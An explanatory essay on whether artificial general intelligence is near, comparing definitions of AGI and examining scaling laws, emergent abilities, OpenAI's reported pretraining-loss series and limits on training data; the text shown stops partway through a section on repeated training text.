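# Is artificial general intelligence near, and can more data, parameters and compute produce it?

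## What does it mean to say that AGI is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive work. The term dates from the 1990s, and for most of its history it referred to a distant goal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes AGI as a target that many of the largest AI organizations now hope to reach within a decade. Some company leaders expect it within a few years, and their companies spend heavily on ever larger systems. Other researchers think that systems built with the same methods, however large, cannot do certain things people do easily, such as learning a new job by doing it.

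The two sides often misunderstand each other because they define AGI differently and confuse the question of when it will come with the question of what it will take to build it.

### How laboratories build today's systems

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The training text is split into tokens, which are often only parts of words. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

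Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations, which is where the six comes from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those only the active ones count.) The size of the model and the amount of text determine the compute, so it is not really a separate ingredient of pretraining.

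Laboratories also use compute in ways that the formula leaves out. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system attempts a task, such as writing a proof or a computer program, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer, at roughly two operations per parameter per token. Our 100-billion-parameter model would use about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations on a chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long, and three billion such answers would use as much compute as its pretraining. The model also runs within a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps.

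### Four ways to define AGI

The economic definition is probably the most familiar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND that language models drafted and RAND's staff checked, defines AGI mainly as a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. OpenAI's charter has similar wording. This definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how much "most" is, and companies have had money at stake in such details. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025, they tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI and agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached it, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

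Surveys of AI researchers ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which compares machines with people task by task. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. A machine could meet the second standard and still fall far short of the first. Such differences in wording also affect researchers' forecasts. In one 2023 survey, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the median date for HLMI.

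A psychometric definition is based on tests of mental ability rather than on economics. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results, and adapt the human tests to machines. Ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories, count for 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

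The total does not show how uneven GPT-5's scores are. The model earned all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, but seven for reasoning, four for vision, and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the score. They also concede that equal weights are one choice among many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, points out that the definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when a person prompts it.

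All of these definitions are based on what a system can do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently it learns instead. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system's builders put in (its priors), how much practice it has had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. He controlled for these factors because a system with unlimited data or enough built-in knowledge can do well at any number of tasks and still fail at the next one.

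Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning underlies the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. To define AGI, it would also have to specify what level of efficiency counts as human, since efficiency comes in degrees. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, one speaker agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. That doubt seems right, because we would still call a brilliant surgeon intelligent if we learned that she had been a slow student.

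A hypothetical example can show how far apart the definitions are in practice. Suppose a laboratory builds a system for desk work. With tools and written instructions, it matches a typical worker in just over half of all occupations, and those occupations produce most of the economy's value. It cannot nurse a patient or lay a pipe. It keeps nothing from one job to the next except notes saved by the software that runs it. It needs ten thousand practice runs to master unfamiliar accounting software, which takes a clerk an afternoon. On the psychometric tests, it gets full marks for everything except storing memories.

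| Definition of AGI | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | Passes | Its occupations produce most of the value |
| HLMI as "most human professions" | Passes | It covers just over half of them |
| HLMI as every task | Fails | It does no physical work |
| Psychometric parity | Fails, at 90% | It stores no long-term memories |
| Human-level learning efficiency | Fails | It needs far more practice than a clerk |

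A forecaster who says "AGI by 2030" and one who says "AGI by 2050" might both expect this machine in 2030. Conversely, a machine with the abilities of a well-educated adult and a person's speed of learning, but no training for a particular job, would do well by the last two definitions but could do few skilled jobs in its first week.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and see the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

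### Has AGI already arrived?

By some definitions, AGI already exists. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*, that current LLMs are generally intelligent. They begin with a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". No individual human knows everything or excels in every field, so they argue that a machine should not have to either. They also argue that we should judge whether machines understand as we judge other people, by what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads.

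Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, sorts the evidence into three ascending levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. It includes a Turing test (a text conversation in which judges must tell person from machine) from March 2025, in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that hardly any person reaches the third.

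They reject Chollet's standard outright, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true of chess masters, but the argument holds only if the task stays the same. When the work keeps changing, as a good deal of human work does, the slow learner falls behind.

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer that the comment wrongly equates success on tests with intelligence. They say the term always meant robust competence in unfamiliar conditions, while a benchmark isolates a narrow skill that developers can train for. They add that very different processes can produce similar behavior. Their best example is a 2025 experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the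 evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway.

Other parts of their case are weaker. They cite 2023 estimates of workplace automation, which are old for this field, and a forecast of slow productivity growth, which depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. Their claim that LLMs struggle with long tasks is also dated. Genewein and colleagues' list of feats from 2026 includes the translation of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, although we can't tell from such a list how closely people steered the work.

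In the reader comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, philosophers criticized Chen and colleagues' comment on other grounds. Tim Maudlin argued that behavior alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, because a large enough look-up table could in principle give the right typed reply to any typed input, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues shift their definition of AGI. They first measure it by what humans can do, and later dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favor of humans.

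Maudlin's objection may well be sound, but it concerns whether a machine deserves the word "intelligent", not whether it will soon do most paid work. For forecasting, it matters more that Chen and colleagues concede that present LLMs do not form independent goals or act unprompted. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered when asked. Such a model could count as general intelligence while people still do most of the world's work.

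### Timing, necessity and sufficiency

People who say "AGI is near and we need more compute to get there" are making two claims and often assuming a third, and each can be true without the others. The timing claim is that AGI will arrive within a few years. The necessity claim is that nobody can reach AGI without further growth in data, parameters or compute. The third, the sufficiency claim, is that scaling current methods, with only incremental improvements, will produce AGI.

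More scale could be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. Suppose AGI requires a hundred times the compute of today's largest training run, and also a way of storing experience that nobody has yet invented. A company that bought only the compute would have a very capable system that still retained nothing about its users from one day to the next. Scale could also be sufficient without being necessary, if enough of it would produce AGI but a better method could do so on existing hardware.

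The necessity claim is also harder to defend than it looks, because methods improve. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run of today's size would do what now takes 81 times as much compute. Anyone who thinks that further growth in compute is indispensable must therefore hold that such gains will run out, that they will not carry over to abilities no system has yet, or that finding them takes ever more compute for experiments. The last is plausible, but it is a claim about how research works and needs its own evidence.

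Even if more compute would be enough to produce AGI, its arrival date would depend on how fast compute grows. Suppose current methods would reach AGI with a thousand times more compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to figures cited by Genewein and colleagues, and at that pace a thousandfold increase would take five years. If spending stopped growing and only the hardware improved, at their figure of 1.5 times a year, it would take seventeen years.

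Even if scaling is not sufficient, the wait for AGI need not be long, because it depends on how long it takes to find and develop whatever is missing. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, maintains that current LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a world model (an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change). Yet in 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer. Sarma and colleagues also describe a more pessimistic possibility, in which current systems lack the capacities for AGI and cannot invent the methods that would supply them. The pace would then depend on human researchers, and the wait would probably be longer.

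A claim that AGI is near should also specify which event is near. A capability may first exist in one laboratory, then spread into ordinary products, and only later affect wages or productivity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045, and both could be right.

### What counts as a current method?

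Critics who say that current methods will fail may mean either of two things by "current methods". The narrow meaning is pretraining alone, which produces a network that has learned only to predict text. The broad meaning covers what laboratories now build, namely large networks that go through pretraining and then RL, and that run with long reasoning and software tools. People who think current methods are sufficient generally have the broad meaning in mind, and Sarma and colleagues include tool use, document retrieval and step-by-step reasoning when they state the position. A critic who shows that predicting text does not teach a system to plan has refuted the claim that pretraining alone is enough, but may have no objection to a system that learns planning through RL and keeps its plans in a file.

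Memory is a hard case for deciding what counts as a current method. Developers make up for models' lack of long-term memory with very long inputs and searches through stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest adding a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters based on experience. If such a module worked, defenders of scaling would call it an incremental improvement, critics would call it the new method that scaling had lacked, and both would claim to have been right. A forecast about "current methods" is therefore of little use unless the forecaster says beforehand which additions would count as new.

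### The main camps

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps, which they present as ideal types. Scaling maximalists, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect AGI to come from larger versions of current systems, with AI helping in the research, possibly in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning is a sound foundation but not enough. Some of them expect targeted inventions to close the gap by the 2040s, while the more skeptical, including Gary Marcus, expect a more radical departure from current methods that may take until the 2050s or beyond. Economic skeptics may accept an early date for the technology but doubt it will change the economy quickly.

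The scheme is useful for classifying people's views, but it ties the question of whether scaling is enough too closely to the question of when AGI will arrive. It has no row for someone who thinks that scaling would work but that the money will run out first, or for someone who thinks that a method is missing but expects researchers, with help from AI systems, to find it by 2029.

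## What do scaling laws predict?

People who expect scale to produce AGI point to scaling laws, which are empirical formulas for how language models' predictions improve as the models grow and train on more text. The improvement follows a smooth curve, so a laboratory can fit the curve to small, cheap models and estimate how well a far larger one will predict text before paying to train it.

The curve tracks the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Each token in the text adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it before seeing it, and the loss is the average over all the tokens. A probability of 1 adds nothing, 1/2 adds 0.69, and 1/100 adds 4.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had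 given four possible tokens equal probability each time.

### Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and plotted the loss separately against parameters, data and compute. Each plot was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes as long as the other two factors did not limit the model, and some of the lines spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, mattered little by comparison.

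"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also concluded from its fitted curves that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about five and a half times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Other laboratories soon built models with similar proportions.

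Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one of their three analyses, they trained models of different sizes with the same compute budget, so smaller models saw more text. Plotted against model size, the loss formed a U, with the best size for that budget at the bottom. As the budget grew, the best size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which training programs usually lower during a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, so short runs ended before the rate had come down and looked worse than they should have compared with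 longer ones.

DeepMind's researchers tested this result by training Chinchilla, a smaller model than their earlier Gopher, on more data with about the same compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. It did better than Gopher on most tests, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

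Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly when a letter that begins "Dear" may go on with "Anna" or with "Paul". A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

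The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the model penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Gopher's would be 1.99. If a laboratory had ten times Chinchilla's compute and divided the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each would grow by the square root of ten, because compute is proportional to their product. The model would have about 221 billion parameters and train on 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties would fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss to about 1.86. Another tenfold increase would bring the loss to 1.81, so a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would cut the gap between its predicted loss and the minimum of 1.69 by about half.

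### Why parameters and data should grow together

Increasing only model size or only training data soon brings little improvement. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, limited data adds 0.163 to the predicted loss however large the model becomes, so the loss cannot fall below 1.85.

The best balance follows from the formula. For a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, a laboratory that makes its model 1% larger must train it on about 1% less text. The larger model lowers the model penalty by α% of its value, and the missing text raises the data penalty by β% of its value. The laboratory should keep enlarging the model until the two changes cancel out, which happens when

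αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with the budget shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which became the rule of thumb.

The published constants are inconsistent with that rule. Put into the equation above, they give about 90 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's budget, which would make Chinchilla itself badly proportioned. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI worked out what had gone wrong in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). Without the original data, they recovered about 240 of the runs from a figure in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula. The published constants fitted these points poorly, and the stated confidence intervals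 were far too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the DeepMind researchers later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early.

The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The exponents α and β are now nearly equal, and the best ratio for Chinchilla's budget is about 18 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann's other two analyses.

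| Training run | Loss with published constants | Loss with corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| A hundred times the compute | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The higher floor leaves less room for improvement, so a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.07. The floor is also uncertain. Refitting the same experiments raised it by 0.13, slightly more than the reduction in loss that the published formula predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. Any estimate of how close current models are to the floor therefore deserves little weight.

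Twenty tokens per parameter also minimizes only the compute needed to train a model to a given loss. A company that expects millions of users will want a smaller model, because the compute used for each answer is proportional to the number of parameters. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Following the rule also requires enough text, and the supply is limited.

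### Loss and abilities

A scaling law predicts average error on text that resembles the training data. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the usual reason for expecting lower error to improve abilities such as mathematics and programming: internet text is the product of human thinking. It contains political arguments, chains of mathematical reasoning and recalled facts, so a model that gets better at predicting it also gets better at modeling the thinking that produced it. This is a good reason to expect abilities to improve as error falls, but it doesn't let us predict which abilities will improve, or when.

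Loss is an average over tokens, so the same reduction can come from an important improvement or a trivial one. Suppose one token in every hundred is the decisive step in an argument, and a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 10% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the loss falls by only 0.022. A model could achieve the same reduction by getting very slightly better at predicting commas.

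In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the 13-billion-parameter version scored well above that.

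Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, they found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities showed up under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, it improved gradually. They also made image-processing networks appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

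A sum with a ten-digit answer illustrates their point. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has the same chance of getting each digit right and that its mistakes are independent.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Loss per digit | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

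A researcher who tested models only up to the 70% row and counted only fully correct answers would have reported that language models cannot add, even though the loss per digit was falling the whole time.

So researchers can predict some jumps if they track the right quantity. But the jump in the last column is still real for anyone who needs the correct sum. A bank account number with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong, and so is a proof with one false step. To predict the jump, researchers must also know in advance which task to watch and how many steps in a row it requires, and nobody knows this for abilities that no model has yet.

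Continuous scores do not always remove the jump in performance. Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models of different sizes at the same pretraining loss. On some tests, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous scores.

### Can loss or compute forecast a test score?

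Loss seems to be a better guide to abilities than size is. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, 2022) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, at many points during training. Across 74 BIG-Bench tasks, a model's perplexity predicted its results better than its size or training compute did. This suggests that a small model trained long enough to match a larger one's perplexity will do about as well on such tasks.

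More recent work tries to predict scores on particular benchmarks. Psychologists have long used a few underlying abilities to explain people's results on many tests, and some researchers have applied the same statistics to language models. Kearns shows that the main "ability" found this way largely reflects the model's size. Another method, from computer science, predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, but it fits the known benchmarks too closely and does worse on new ones. Kearns combines the two approaches, treating size as affecting a model's abilities and abilities as affecting its scores, and allows for some measurement error. When fitted to a large public leaderboard, the combined method predicted scores on benchmarks not used in the fitting more accurately than the computer science method did. This is useful progress, but it concerns existing tests that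 many models have already taken.

A forecast can also go wrong because of the test it uses. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute, and treats 90% as a stand-in for AGI. The curve levels off near 95%, and Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI. But scores on any test flatten as they approach the maximum, so the flattening is little evidence of what the models could do on harder questions. Shukla also bases the curve on only two models and mistakenly applies an exponent of 0.34 to compute, when in Hoffmann's formula it applies to parameters. When parameters and data grow together, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.34 it would remove more than half, so Shukla's curve nears its ceiling with much too little compute.

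Scaling laws are also limited as forecasts because their constants hold for only one training method and one kind of data. A laboratory that improves its data gets a new curve rather than just moving further along the old one. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the size of this effect. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, and they trained small models on different combinations of the two. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same performance 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used about 10¹⁹ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models.

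Patel and Han could not compare their models by loss, because models trained on different text differ in which text they predict well. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. The same problem affects the most important recent figures on pretraining.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

Laboratories have usually kept the loss of their best models secret. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how the company's models have improved since GPT-3.5. The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Pachocki reports their log-perplexity, another name for the loss, on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase that the company holds back from training. He wants developers to compare their models this way and to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor the results better.

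GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, Pachocki writes, it began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is customary, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 over the series. (The figures lie far below Chinchilla's irreducible loss because they come from different text. Program code is much more predictable than ordinary prose, and every data set has its own floor.)

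The improvement was very uneven. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The earlier decline was also uneven. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by about 0.08, as much as the slower line falls in three and a half years. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

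Hendrycks and colleagues' psychometric score more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while pretraining loss hardly changed. This counts against treating pretraining loss as a measure of intelligence in general. Most of the gain must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, greatly increases abilities without lowering perplexity at all.

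The plateau doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working, either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI could do better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute by using more of it after pretraining. Doing this on a larger model would have taken longer, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Part of the plateau may also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokenizer cuts a file into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicts the file equally well has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. According to thezvi, it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

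The steep fall in 2026 is harder to interpret. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI systems helping with the work, although he says they contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests a more mundane version of this explanation, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, in a model from about March 2026 code-named Spud, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and scale up quickly on computers it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone shows a better one. If gw is right, the seven-fold acceleration comes mostly from OpenAI catching up, and the pace should slow once it has.

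The philosopher Toby Ord has a different worry, which thezvi reports but doubts, that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement. The test text is small and all code, so a laboratory that adds more code to its training data will lower its loss on OpenAI's codebase even if its models get no better at anything else. Pachocki himself says that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they trained on.

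Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its MAI-2 Base on the same text with the same tokenizer. By thezvi's account it scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company's model has therefore scored well below GPT-4, so the fall is less likely to be specific to OpenAI's models. The low scores could still be due to both companies training on more code than they used to.

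Even if the fall is real, the link between particular losses and particular abilities is much weaker evidence than it looks. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so he matched them up afterwards. thezvi notes that nearly everything about these models improved over the same years, and the models that did the mathematics also had better training after pretraining. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind who say that a low perplexity does not prove that a model is accurate.

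Pachocki does make one testable forecast. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 rate, a laboratory would go from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. He also expects progress to appear slower as the loss nears its unknown floor, while smaller gains bring larger leaps in ability. That could well be true, since the last tokens a model learns to predict may be the ones that take the most thought. But it would also make the theory hard to refute, because its supporters could take a slowdown in the loss as a sign that the largest gains were close. The series also doesn't show how much of the gain came from scale, because OpenAI did not publish the parameters, data or compute behind each point.

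## What would more training data yield?

What a model gains from extra text depends on what the text contains, although Hoffmann's formula counts every token the same. Web text supplies facts, writing styles, and step-by-step procedures for tasks such as long division and descaling a kettle. Any large sample already contains the common ones, so additional text mostly adds rare ones. If a drug interaction appears once in every 100 billion tokens, a training set of 1 trillion tokens will contain about ten mentions, and one of 10 trillion about a hundred.

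*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple version of this from Meta, where the researchers trained over a thousand models on different kinds of text. Words that were common in the test text but rare or missing in the training text raised the loss, and no training set covered all of them.

Text can also teach skills that go beyond its subject. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that replacing up to half of a model's English training text with Python code did not worsen its results on English tasks. Scores on one reasoning test jumped as soon as any code was added, possibly because code teaches a model to keep track of how a situation changes.

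### How much text is there?

In the first version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that language models would use up high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision moved the date to 2028, and Chai and Xiong still cited it in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (September 2026).

The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, which suggests that the searchable web has about 250 billion pages. The average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

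250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is of poor quality, and from experiments with filtering, they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without losing much performance. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which multiplies its value by perhaps three to five. After both adjustments, they estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

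The largest training sets known in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. "Will we run out of data?" (2024) combined this trend with a projection based on compute and gave an 80% chance that models would use the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. It would happen sooner if companies trained small models on extra text to make them cheap to run.

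The first forecast failed because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could be better training data than books and papers, and that repeating text did little harm. The estimate of usable text grew thirtyfold in two years, although the web had hardly grown. Any date for running out of data therefore depends heavily on what developers learn to use.

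Elon Musk has nevertheless claimed that AI companies have exhausted all human data, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever has claimed that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes both claims. According to Epoch's figures, Musk was wrong about text in general, though companies may well have exhausted the best sources.

### When would a laboratory need more?

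A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use about 850 times as much compute as Chinchilla's. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations, so this run's model should have about 2 trillion parameters and train on 41 trillion tokens. A laboratory that multiplies its compute by 625 should multiply parameters and tokens by 25 each.

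| Compute | Parameters | Tokens needed | Share of the 300 trillion available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 14% |
| 54 times more | 15 trillion | 300 trillion | 100% |
| 625 times more | 51 trillion | 1,020 trillion | 340% |

If its compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues cite, the laboratory would get from the first row to the second in about three years and to the third in under five.

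Beyond the second row, the laboratory could still make progress by enlarging the model without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, before the gains ran out, this could improve the model as much as a further hundredfold increase in well-proportioned compute would. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, having 300 trillion tokens instead of 1,020 trillion in the third row would raise the loss by only 0.004. But this applies the formula far beyond the range of the experiments it is based on. The loss is also an average, so the rare cases that extra text supplies hardly affect it.

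The shortage is much worse in some areas. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medicine, mathematics, high-quality code and languages other than English. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, a standard collection of web text has only around 100 million tokens of Basque or Slovenian after filtering. By Chinchilla's rule, that is enough to train a model with about 7 million parameters.

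### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion different tokens, and then trained the same kind of model four times over on a quarter of that text. The loss was only 0.5% higher. From some 180 such runs they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes (epochs) after the first, and R\* is a constant of about 15. Four passes over the original text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unrepeated text, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times, however many passes are made.

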